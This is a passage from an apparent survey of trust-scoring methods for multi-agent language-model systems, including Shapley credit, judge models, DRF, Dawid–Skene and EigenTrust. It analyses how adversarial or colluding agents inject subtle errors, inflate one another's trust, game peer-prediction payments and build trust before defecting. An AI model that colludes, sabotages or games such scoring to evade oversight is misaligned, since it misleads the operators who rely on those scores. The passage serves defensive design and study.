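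Individual agents are harder to score on long answers. When a coordinating model merges five summaries into one, the grade applies to a text that no agent submitted. Debate adds a difficulty even when there is an answer key, because the key shows which agents finished with a wrong answer but not which agent persuaded them. Marking the final answers would penalise an honest agent that lost the argument as heavily as the agent that misled it, while marking the initial answers would miss an adversary that starts with the right answer and then misleads the others in the discussion. Zhang and colleagues argue that an individual agent's contribution to a debate is never observed. That is too strong for short answers with a key, but it describes open-ended work well.

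The simplest response is to give every member the team's grade. Agents that always work together then keep identical scores, so the system cannot use the scores to choose among them. To distinguish between them, it needs to estimate what each one contributed.

### Dividing the reward by Shapley value

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh address the credit problem in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*. The team's answer receives a reward r between −1 and 1, and each agent receives a contribution c that measures its part in producing that answer. The trust score, which starts at 0.5, then changes by

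new score = old score × (1 + η · c · r),

where η is a learning rate, set to 0.1 in the experiments. They compute contributions in one of two ways, depending on whether the agents communicate.

For agents that work alone and whose answers a fixed formula combines, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. It asks how much the reward changes when an agent joins a team that is still forming, and averages that change over every order in which the members could join. For N agents, this comes to

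cᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)!/N!] · (R(S with i) − R(S)),

where S runs over all groups that do not contain agent i, |S| is the size of the group, and R(S) is the reward the group would get if the system combined only its answers.

Suppose agents A and B vote for the right answer and agent C votes for a wrong one. A team scores 1 if its joint answer is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if it ties or has no members. A alone scores 1, but A and C together tie and score 0, so C lowers the score by 1 when it joins A. The table shows how much each agent changes the team's score when it joins, for each of the six possible orders.

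| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 5/6 | 5/6 | −2/3 |

The three averages add up to 1, the reward of the full team. With r = 1 and η = 0.1, the scores of A and B rise by 8.3%, and C's falls by 6.7% even though the team succeeded.

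The update formula seems to raise the wrong agents' trust scores when the team fails. Suppose B gives the same wrong answer as C, so that the two outvote A and the reward is −1. Every sign in the calculation flips, so B and C now have Shapley values of −5/6 each, and A has 2/3. If the system puts these values straight into the formula, a negative contribution times a negative reward gives a positive change. B and C would gain 8.3% each, and A, which was right, would lose 6.7%. An adversary could then build up trust by making failures worse.

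Whether this happens depends on how the system scales the contributions. Ebrahimi and colleagues state in their conference slides that a team's contributions add up to 1. The failing team's Shapley values add up to −1, so they need rescaling, and the natural way is to divide each value by the total. B and C then have contributions of 5/6 each, and A has −2/3. Multiplying these by the reward of −1 lowers the scores of B and C and raises A's, as it should. With this scaling, c · r always equals the agent's original Shapley value, whatever the sign of the reward. The objection therefore applies to unscaled values and to any scaling that keeps their signs, but not to this one.

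The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because the system has to work out the reward for every possible group of agents. Five agents form 32 groups, including the empty one, and twenty form about a million. When an answer key and a voting rule determine the rewards, the system can calculate them with simple arithmetic. When agents talk to one another, each group might have had a different discussion and reached different answers, so the system would have to run the debate again for every group.

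### Dividing the reward by a judge

For teams that communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use a judge model. It receives the question, the final answer, every agent's output and a log of the messages, then assigns each agent a share of the responsibility for the final answer. Because the log shows who changed an answer after reading whose message, the judge can in principle trace a failure to the agent that caused it. The agents never see their shares, so they cannot tailor their behaviour to them.

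In the paper's two worked examples, the judge's shares are never negative, unlike Shapley values, which can be. A share measures how much an agent influenced the result, and Ebrahimi and colleagues point out in an appendix that it does not distinguish good influence from bad. Only the team's reward determines whether an agent's score rises or falls, so an agent with a large share gains when the team is right and loses when it is wrong.

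Under the formula above, an agent with a share of zero would keep its score in either case. However, the numbers in the two worked examples match the formula, to within 0.0002, only if the system first subtracts the equal share 1/N (0.2 for five agents) from each agent's contribution. The table compares the resulting changes in an agent's score.

| Team's answer | Agent's share | Formula as stated | Relative to an equal share |
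|---|---|---|---|
| Right (r = 1) | 0.4 | +4% | +2% |
| Right (r = 1) | 0 | 0% | −2% |
| Wrong (r = −1) | 0.4 | −4% | −2% |
| Wrong (r = −1) | 0 | 0% | +2% |

The two versions have nearly the same effect on a weighted vote, which depends only on the ratios between weights. Under both, an agent with a share of 0.4 gains or loses about 4% relative to an agent with a share of zero. The subtraction mainly stops all the scores from drifting up in a team that usually succeeds and down in one that usually fails. This is useful if a coordinating model reads the scores themselves, not just their ratios, because it may treat an agent with a score of 0.1 as nearly worthless.

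A judge that mistakes activity for influence can reward an adversary or penalize an honest agent. Suppose an adversary argues at length for a wrong answer, the other agents reject that answer, and the team is right. The adversary had little influence on the final answer and should get a small share, but the judge gives it a large one, so its score rises with the team's success. An honest agent that argues for the right answer and loses should get a share near zero. If the judge gives it a large share because it dominated the discussion, its score falls for a failure it tried to prevent.

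The worked examples raise some doubt about how well the judge assigns blame. In one, the team answered C to a multiple-choice question when B was correct. The judge assigned 0.4 of the blame to each of two agents, 0.2 to a third and none to the other two. Ebrahimi and colleagues present this as a success because the judge traced the failure to one adversary's influence and spared the two faithful agents. However, the other agent given 0.4 answered B every time the log records its answer. The agent given 0.2 answered C throughout, and its score did not change. In the second example, too, an agent that gave the team's wrong answer throughout received exactly the average share of blame and kept its score. The judge also reads the agents' reasons and may have had grounds for these decisions, but the recorded answers alone do not support them.

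### How far the scores separated the agents

In the main experiments, all five agents ran on the same small model, which was Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Two agents were faithful, and the other three had instructions to secretly introduce subtle errors. For each question, the system randomly drew six links between pairs of agents, sometimes linking the same pair twice, and linked agents read each other's answers. A coordinator running on the same model was given the trust scores and wrote the final answer. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, served as the judge.

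Ebrahimi and colleagues plot the scores over 100 questions for two of these teams: Qwen on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and Llama on open-ended research questions. They report that adversaries received lower scores in both teams, although they were the majority. The plotted scores range from 0.25 to 0.60, so a faithful agent never had more than about 2.4 times the weight of an adversary. This difference is less extreme than that between the log-odds weights of a strong and a mediocre agent, but it can be enough for a faithful minority to win a weighted vote. Two faithful agents outweigh three adversaries if each faithful agent's score is more than 1.5 times each adversary's.

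A perfect judge would bring the scores that far apart quickly. If it divided the blame for every failure equally among the three adversaries, the ratio of a faithful agent's score to an adversary's would grow by about 3.4% with each failure and reach 1.5 after twelve. Nine successes would be enough if the judge divided the credit for each one equally between the two faithful agents. Real shares can be much more even. In the second worked example they range only from 0.15 to 0.25, and at that rate the scores take about 40 questions to move equally far apart.

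The effect of the trust scores is clearest in teams whose agents did not communicate. The system turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then averaged the embeddings, weighted by trust score, and returned the answer closest to that average. With Llama agents and contributions measured by Shapley values, trust scores raised accuracy over equal weights from 54.0% to 57.6% on GSM8K, from 27.0% to 32.75% on MATH (competition problems), and from 35% to 37% on multiple-choice mathematics and statistics. These gains of two to six points came from the scores, since only the weights differed.

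Ebrahimi and colleagues also argue that scores based on the judge's shares closely approximate scores based on Shapley values, because the two follow similar paths over time. But the judge's scores come from teams that communicated, and the Shapley scores come from teams that did not. The comparison therefore shows that both methods eventually lowered the adversaries' scores, not that the judge would assign anything close to the Shapley value on a given question.

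### How much depends on the judge

When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge of a Qwen team on GSM8K, the team's accuracy fell by 54% from 75.5%. That leaves about 35% if the fall is relative, or 21.5% if it is in percentage points. Both figures are far below the 65% that the same kind of team reached when the coordinator received no trust scores, so keeping scores with a bad judge made the team much less accurate than keeping none.

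The new judge sometimes made elementary errors, such as returning two shares for a team of five or giving shares in an unusable format. Its scores also swung up and down instead of settling. The judge was smaller than the agents whose work it assessed. The experiment compares a fairly capable judge with a very weak one, so it shows little about how judges of intermediate ability would perform.

A judge can also do harm by grading the team's answer wrongly. On HumanEval, a benchmark in which models complete short programs, the judge, GPT-4o mini, received a reference solution and tests along with the team's program, yet it often gave full marks to programs that did not work. Before any discussion, a single Llama agent solved 32% of a sample of 50 problems. After the discussion, the coordinator with trust scores solved 16% when the agents communicated in a chain and 12% when the links were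 random. A single faithful agent solved 16% after the discussion under both arrangements, so the trust scores recovered none of the accuracy lost to the adversaries.

A wrong grade does more damage than a missing one because it reverses the direction of the update. Suppose the judge passes a fraction f of the team's wrong answers as right. An agent that causes a failure loses a little trust when the judge catches it and gains the same amount when the judge misses it, so its average loss per failure is 1 − 2f of what it should be. If the judge misses a quarter of the failures, the system learns from them half as fast, and if it misses more than half, agents gain trust on average by causing failures. These errors matter most when the team usually fails, as it did on HumanEval, because nearly all the evidence about the agents then comes from failures. For programs, a system that has the tests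 can easily improve on this by running them and using a judge only to divide the resulting reward.

### Why not ask the judge?

If a system needs a strong judge to keep its trust scores accurate, it may do better to let the judge answer the questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier system, in which each model tracks its own errors and checks whether its answers to a repeated question agree. The models then vote with weights that reflect their reliability, and a stronger model reviews the result. Ebrahimi and colleagues object that the system takes the agents' cooperation for granted, and they ask why the stronger model doesn't do the whole task. The same question applies to their own design, and in discussing HumanEval they concede that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better.

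Their experiments cannot settle the matter because they don't include GPT-4o mini answering alone. The team isn't obviously cheaper either. Each round of communication requires two calls to the judge, one to grade the answer and one to divide the credit, and the second includes a message log that grows with the number of agents and links. When the log gets too long, a compression step shortens it and may remove details needed to divide the credit.

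The objection is strongest when the judge grades every question without outside help. Grading a disputed diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. When checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with the centre of the circle, the system could check every submitted answer and choose one that passes, without keeping trust scores.

It is weaker when the correct answer comes from another source. For example, a forecast can be graded after the event, and a program after its users have found the faults. The judge then only has to work out which agents influenced which others, and it may not need to solve the problem to do that. This feedback arrives too late to help with the original question, but it can improve the weights for later ones.

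Trust scores can also reduce the use of an expensive judge. A system could have the judge grade the first 100 questions, then fix the scores and answer the next 10,000 without it. The judge would see about 1% of the questions. This works if the agents stay as reliable as they were during grading. Ebrahimi and colleagues' system calls its judge throughout, so their results do not show how accurate the scores remain after grading stops. An agent that knew when grading would end could also earn a high score first and then give bad answers without losing it.

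### DRF: team members as graders

A system can avoid a separate judge by having the agents grade one another's work. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, use such grades as a substitute for known accuracy. In each round, every selected agent proposes a solution, and the other selected agents grade it. The system averages the grades, giving more weight to graders with better reputations. If gⱼᵢ is the grade that agent j gives agent i, and rⱼ is agent j's reputation, agent i's overall grade is

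gᵢ = Σⱼ φⱼ gⱼᵢ, with φⱼ = exp(rⱼ)/Σₖ exp(rₖ).

Reputations lie between 0 and 1, so the most trusted grader counts at most e (about 2.7) times as much as the least trusted. This keeps any single grader from dominating the average, but it also lets a large group of bad graders retain most of its influence, however low their reputations fall.

An agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. If its overall grade g reaches a threshold set for the task, the reputation rises:

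new r = r + 0.1 · g · (1 − r).

The rise gets smaller as r approaches 1. If the grade is below the threshold, the reputation falls:

new r = r − 0.1 · g · r.

Lou and colleagues write that worse grades should lower an agent's reputation more, but their second formula multiplies the penalty by the grade, so worse grades lower it less. With grades scaled from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.6 and a reputation of 0.5, an agent graded 0.5 loses 0.025, an agent graded 0.1 loses 0.005, and an agent graded zero loses nothing. Replacing g with 1 − g would fix this. The mistake may exist only in the paper, since the reported reputations of weak agents did fall.

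DRF uses reputations to choose which agents work on the next task. It ranks the agents by a sum of reputation, cost and a bonus for agents that it has seldom chosen,

√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the total number of selections so far and nᵢ is the number for agent i. The bonus addresses a problem that any score-based selection creates: an agent that makes a poor start might never be chosen again and so could never show that it is good. The bonus grows while the agent waits, until the system gives it another try. Choosing agents has a stronger effect than weighting their votes, because an agent left out of a task has no influence on it at all.

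All agents in the tests ran on DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to perform at low, medium or high ability. Low-ability agents also represented malicious ones, on the assumption that both give wrong answers. DRF chose three agents from a pool for programming problems and five for logic puzzles. Lou and colleagues compared DRF with several other systems. DyLAN, in which agents also rate one another, came closest.

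| Task and system | Pool of 6 | Pool of 12 | Pool of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, DyLAN | 80.2% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| Programming, DRF | 84.3% | 86.5% | 92.9% |
| Logic puzzles, DyLAN | 62.5% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Logic puzzles, DRF | 64.6% | 65.9% | 70.5% |

DRF leads by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The comparison does not include a majority vote over the same agents, and it tests the grading, reputations and selection together, so it is unclear how much the reputations contribute. The bad agents in the test write poor solutions on every task, which makes them easier to identify than agents that make occasional, well-hidden errors. They apparently still graded others fairly, because the published grading instructions contain no ability level.

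DRF labels an agent trustworthy and stops checking it once its reputation reaches 0.9, which would help an agent that plans to misuse its reputation. An agent that receives grades of 0.9 rises from 0.5 to that threshold in 18 rounds.

In the tests, the graders ran on the same model as the agents they graded. Every member of the team could therefore give high grades to an error that DeepSeek-R1 tends to miss, which would raise the reputation of the agent that made it.

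## Scores learned from agreement and from agents' ratings of one another

Many questions have no answer key, no tests to run and no judge better than the agents. When a company's agents sort a million unlabelled product descriptions, for example, the only evidence of each agent's reliability is how its answers compare with the others'.

A system can score agents from their agreement or their ratings of one another in three ways. First, it can mark an agent right whenever it gives the most common answer, and use that mark in an ordinary update rule such as the Beta score. Second, it can estimate the correct answers and the agents' accuracies together, so that each estimate improves the other. Dawid and Skene introduced this method in 1979 to combine doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients. Third, it can have the agents rate one another's work and combine the ratings, usually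 giving more weight to raters that are well rated.

### One round of Dawid–Skene estimation

Five agents answer five yes-or-no questions.

| Agent | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no | yes | no |

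Dawid and Skene's full model gives each agent a separate error rate for every possible correct answer. A simpler version gives each agent a single accuracy.

1. Take the majority answers as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each agent's accuracy against that guess. Agents 1 and 2 match it on four questions out of five (80%), and agents 3, 4 and 5 on three (60%).
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate how probable each answer is. On Q5, the two agents that said yes each have odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and the three that said no each have odds of 1.5 to 1. Yes is therefore favoured by 4² to 1.5³, or 16 to 3.4, which is a probability of 83%.

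The new probabilities overturn the majority answer to Q5. The next round uses them to estimate the agents' accuracies, counting an answer that is 83% likely to be right as 0.83 of a correct answer. The estimates rise to 91% for agents 1 and 2 and fall to 45% for the others. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing, which here happens near 100% and 40%. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation. No round can make the observed votes less likely under the model, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best.

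Scoring by agreement with the majority would have marked agents 1 and 2 wrong on Q5. Dawid–Skene corrects this by using their record on the other questions. However, agents 1 and 2 could be copies of one model and both be wrong on Q5. The table would be the same, and the calculation would favour them just as strongly.

### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

These estimates assume, much as Condorcet's theorem does, that the agents' errors are independent given the correct answer and that most agents do better than chance. If both assumptions hold, agents that often agree are usually agreeing on the correct answer, and their accuracies can be calculated from their rates of agreement.

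For questions with two possible answers, the accuracies follow from simple algebra. Agents 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three agents, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Agent 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, agent 2 80%, and agent 3 70%.

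Agreement between two agents gives only one equation, which is not enough to estimate each agent's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to two language-model classifiers and uses 400 human labels to set the starting values.

The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 80% and 70%. Ruling out the lower accuracies requires assuming that most agents do better than chance.

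In theory, the ambiguity disappears when there are three or more possible answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that the pattern of answers then determines each agent's accuracy, even if all the agents are worse than chance. The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, and that at least three agents have an accuracy different from that of random guessing.

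In practice, the calculation can still reach the wrong solution. When Rozza and colleagues gave it one answer from each of nine models, a mirrored solution fitted the votes better than the sensible one but was right only about 9% of the time. The calculation reached the mirrored solution every time it started by assuming that each model was right 30% of the time, and never when it started from 60%. It therefore still matters that the calculation starts by assuming the agents are competent. An output that rarely matches the most common answer is a sign that the calculation may have reached the mirrored solution.

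### How far real models depart from independence

Rozza and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. Models from the same family did so no more often than unrelated ones, so choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem. Adding a shared tempting wrong answer to the statistical model did not help, and it slightly lowered accuracy when each language model supplied several answers.

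When agents make the same errors, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. On the multiple-choice questions, Rozza and colleagues also tested two of Ai and colleagues' methods for estimating accuracy from agreement. Both ranked the nine models in almost the same order as scoring against the answer key, but overestimated their accuracy by 10 and 14 percentage points on average. Dawid–Skene's confidence in its final answers averaged 99%, although only 77% were right. It had counted eight answers from the same model as independent evidence.

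Debate makes the answers even less independent. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had small teams of agents debate logic puzzles about who is lying. Agents that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and one team's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. A system that learns from agreement should therefore use the answers agents gave before the debate, because agreement afterward may only show that some agents switched to the majority's answer.

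### What label-free weights achieve

Despite these shared errors, weights based on agreement worked well in Rozza and colleagues' main test. They used nine models, each with up to 3 billion parameters, and 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and school mathematics. They estimated the models' accuracies on half the questions and tested the weights on the other half, repeating this for ten splits. Each model gave a single answer in one condition and eight in another, where its vote was divided among the eight.

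| Weights | One answer per model | Eight answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Log-odds, accuracies from an answer key | 73.0% | 76.2% |
| Log-odds, accuracies from agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |

Weights learned from agreement did about as well as weights learned from an answer key. With single answers, they beat a majority vote by nine points, but the best model alone scored 75.0%. With eight answers, they beat that model by about two points, mostly because it was weak at school mathematics and other models were stronger.

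The gain over the majority is large because the team members' accuracies varied widely, from 24% to 75%. The test also included no adversaries. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) included two adversaries among its twelve voters, which were right only 35% to 50% of the time. Dawid–Skene beat a majority vote by six to seven points. But these adversaries voted independently, so the simulation did not test collusion.

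### Four colluders among ten

Suppose four of ten agents collude and submit the same wrong answer to a hard question. The six honest agents work independently and split evenly among three other answers, one of them correct. Each colluder agrees with three other agents, while each honest agent agrees with only one. A plurality vote picks the wrong answer, four votes to two. Scoring by agreement also gives the colluders higher trust scores, so their votes carry more weight on later questions.

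Suppose an agent's new weight is the total weight of the other agents that gave the same answer. If every agent starts with a weight of 1, each colluder then has 3 and each honest agent has 1. On the next question, all six honest agents could find the correct answer and still lose by 12 to 6. If the agents repeat their original pattern of answers, the colluders' share of the total weight rises from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95%.

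Dawid–Skene does no better if it starts from the most common answer. After this one question, it estimates that the colluders are always right and the honest agents are always wrong, and further rounds do not change this estimate.

Colluding agents can get higher agreement scores than honest ones unless the honest agents are right often enough. Suppose four of ten agents always give the same wrong answer, while the other six are each independently right with probability p and never share a wrong answer with any other agent. An honest agent then agrees with 5p² others on average, and a colluder agrees with three. Honest agents therefore score higher only if p is above about 77%. At 75%, an honest agent agrees with about 2.8 others on average, so the colluders still score higher.

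Comparing each agent with the most common answer works better at that level of accuracy. The correct answer gets the most votes on 53% of questions, the colluders' answer gets the most on 17%, and the rest are ties. If the system breaks ties at random, it marks honest agents as correct about 57% of the time and colluders about 32%. This advantage disappears on questions hard enough to make the honest agents disagree with one another.

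### An agent that is right alone

Scoring by agreement can also penalise an agent for knowing more than the others. Suppose ten agents answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All ten are right on 80 of them, but on the other 20, nine agents share a misconception and only the tenth is right. Agreement with the majority gives the nine a score of 100% and the tenth 80%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 100%. If the 20 questions form a category with its own trust score, the tenth agent's estimated accuracy there is zero, and a log-odds rule would count its correct votes as evidence for the wrong answer.

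Adding more questions of the same kind only strengthens the mistake, but checking a few answers can expose it. If ten of the 100 questions are drawn at random, there is about a 90% chance that the tenth agent alone was right on at least one of them.

Dissenting agents who are right are more likely to prevail if they have agreed with the majority on other questions and other agents have not. On a third of the questions in Rozza and colleagues' test, at least one model gave the correct answer, but that answer did not get more votes than every other. Majority voting got 6% of these questions right, because of ties. Weights learned from agreement got 45% right with one answer per model and 56% with eight. An average of 2.4 models supported the correct answer on these questions, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that no other agent supports.

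Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, get more information from a minority by also asking people to predict how others will vote. Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction was that 75% would. The method chooses "no", because 35% gave that answer and only 25% were predicted to. "No" is more popular than predicted because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others will get it wrong.

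Ai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models by calculating the predictions from past patterns of agreement. In Rozza and colleagues' test, this adaptation scored 69.1%, higher than a majority vote but lower than Dawid–Skene with single answers, which scored 72.3%.

### Paying for informative reports

If agents benefit from higher scores, scoring by agreement gives them a reason to report what they expect others to say. Suppose the correct answer is yes on 90% of questions, and two honest agents are each independently right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions. An agent that always says yes agrees with an honest one 74% of the time, so it gets a higher score.

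Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to remove this incentive. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed an early version in 2005. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) gave a simple rule for agents that answer many questions. An agent earns 1 if it agrees with another agent on the same question, and loses 1 if its answer to one question matches the other agent's answer to a different question. The penalty offsets agreement that comes from both agents favouring a common answer. In the example, an agent that always says yes earns 0.74 − 0.74 = 0 on average, while two honest agents earn 0.68 − 0.615, or about 0.065 each.

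Under this rule, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. But there are other equilibria, and the table compares several for two agents that are right 80% of the time, when yes and no are equally common.

| What both agents do | Same question | Different questions | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
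| Report the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say yes if the question has an even number of words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that half the questions have an even number of words. Answers based on word count carry no information about the correct answers, yet agents that give them score higher than honest agents. Colluding agents can agree on such a rule in advance, and copies of one model might follow a similar shortcut without coordinating.

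People also find these equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, 2014), participants in a repeated game with peer-prediction payments learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, whereas most people were truthful when the payments did not depend on others' reports.

For language models, the payments matter only if training rewards higher scores or an agent's operator profits from them. Otherwise, the formula can still measure how informative an agent's answers are.

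### EigenTrust

When agents rate one another, a system needs a way to determine whose ratings are reliable. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina addressed this problem in 2003 with EigenTrust, which they designed for file-sharing networks where some members spread fake files. It gives more weight to ratings from agents that others trust.

Let sᵢⱼ be the number of good experiences agent i has had with agent j, minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust replaces negative values with zero and divides each rater's values by their total:

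cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

The agents' ratings of one another form the trust matrix, with one row for each rater. Each row is scaled to add up to 1, so an agent cannot gain influence by giving more or higher ratings. The disadvantage is that an agent with a terrible record gets a zero, the same score as an agent the rater has no experience with.

In the example below, A and B are honest, while C and D collude. C behaves well enough to earn some trust from A and B.

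| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every agent starts with a trust of 0.25. At each step, an agent's new trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current trust. After one step, A and B have 0.2 each, C has 0.35 and D has 0.25. At every step, A and B pass a fifth of their trust to C, and the colluders, C and D, never pass any back. After ten steps, the colluders hold about 95% of the total trust.

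EigenTrust therefore gives a special role to agents that the operator trusts in advance. The full update is

new tⱼ = (1 − a) · Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a · pⱼ,

where p divides a total of 1 among the agents trusted in advance, and a is the fraction of trust that returns to them at each step. If the operator trusts only A and sets a to 0.5, the colluders' share settles at 17%. With a = 0.2 it settles at 44%. A larger a gives more protection but makes the result depend less on the ratings and more on the operator's choice. If the operator picks C by mistake, C and D end up with all the trust.

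Lou and colleagues' *DRF* starts with no trusted agents, so a large group of colluders could raise their own reputations by grading one another highly.

### One shared grader

EigenTrust depends on having many raters with different experiences. If a single judge supplies all the ratings, every row of the matrix is the same, so weighting raters by their trustworthiness has no effect. If no agents are trusted in advance, the calculation then finishes after one step and returns scores proportional to the judge's grades.

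A shared grader stops colluding agents from giving one another high ratings, but there are no other graders to offset its errors. If five independent graders each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. Five copies of one grader that make the same mistakes are right only 80% of the time. Using independent graders also makes it easier to spot one that regularly disagrees with the rest.

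Zhang and colleagues include EigenTrust among their baselines, but they compute it from the same quality grades they use for the Beta score and TrueSkill. Their results do not show how well it works when agents rate one another independently.

### Peer rating among language models

In *WISE*, Cherian, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tested peer ratings on visual puzzles and questions about charts. Some models proposed solutions. The graders, which sometimes included the solvers, marked each solution as wrong, uncertain or right and explained their verdicts. A coordinating model turned the explanations into feedback for the next round. After the debate, an extended version of the Dawid–Skene model estimated the error rates of both solvers and graders and corrected the grades.

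In one set-up, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 solved 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions and graded one another's solutions. A majority vote scored 63.9%, weighting answers by the original grades scored 66.2%, and weighting them by the corrected grades scored 68.1%.

The original grades did better than a majority vote in seven of eight set-ups, by 0.5 to 2.3 points, and did worse by 2.0 points in the other. The corrected grades, which Cherian and colleagues report for seven set-ups, did better in all seven, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. Standard Dawid–Skene differed less from the majority vote, ranging from 1.5 points better to 1.2 points worse. Cherian and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

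These gains come partly from the graders examining the solution to the current question, which could help even a system with no memory of past performance. The further gain from correcting the grades is better evidence that tracking graders' errors helps. None of the models was told to grade dishonestly.

### Counted events or the model's own judgement

Agents can rate one another's conduct instead of grading answers. Each agent can then update its own trust in the others, or it can only report events, from which the system calculates trust by a fixed rule. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches in repeated negotiations.

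Five agents negotiated over five issues, such as the budget and location of a project, and a deal needed the support of four. One agent secretly tried to prevent any deal. The same agents met for 20 games, and the only thing they carried from one game to the next was a set of trust scores for the others. Sarker and colleagues ran each series ten times and compared three ways of updating the scores:

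- The model counted helpful and unhelpful actions, such as a compromise or an unexplained reversal, and a Beta rule that discounts old evidence calculated the score.
- The model scored each agent on five set measures of conduct and updated its trust itself.
- The model chose its own criteria and updated its trust itself.

The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, Sarker and colleagues checked how often an honest agent gave the saboteur the lowest score. When scores were based on counted events, this happened in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. When the models chose their own criteria, Gemini reached about 98%, but Grok only 75% to 89%. With the set measures, Grok reached 96% to 97%, but Gemini only 74% to 77%. Only counting events worked well for both models, though each model did better with one of the other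 methods.

The fixed rule still depends on which events the model reports. The agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about honest agents, so the saboteur's score stayed near its starting value of 0.5 while the honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80.

Accurate scores alone did not lead to more deals. In a second setting, with one hard bargainer, Grok agents without trust scores reached a deal in 45.5% of games. With scores based on counted events but no advice on using them, they reached one in 35.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Sarker and colleagues replayed the same scores with instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes, the rate rose to 66.0%. They call this loss of deals from poor use of trust the "trust–agreement gap".

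The instructions worked only when the scores were informative. Giving every agent a score of 0.5 or a random score did not significantly raise the number of deals. Gemini's own criteria identified the saboteur most reliably, but in the setting with two hard bargainers, its scores made no significant difference to its deals, with or without instructions.

A weighted vote applies the trust scores by formula, so votes from low-scoring agents count for less. When a coordinating model reads the scores and writes the final answer, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' system, it could still follow agents whose scores mark them as unreliable.

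## Agents that behave well and defect later

The rules for updating trust scores all treat an agent's past answers as a guide to its next one. In a build-then-defect attack, also called an on-off attack, an agent answers honestly until the system trusts it, then submits wrong answers. A person can do this by registering an agent that runs on a good model, waiting until its score is high, and then changing its instructions, so the attack doesn't require a model that schemes on its own initiative.

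Zhang and colleagues relate the attack to a 2026 *ETRI Journal* article by Park and colleagues on financial deliberation among language-model agents. They cite it for the observation that an agent can first build trust among its peers and later inject fabricated information. This kind of trust is other agents' readiness to believe a message, and it can exist without a trust score. A trust score also helps the attacker by giving its vote more weight, even if no other agent believes it.

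### Four explanations for one record

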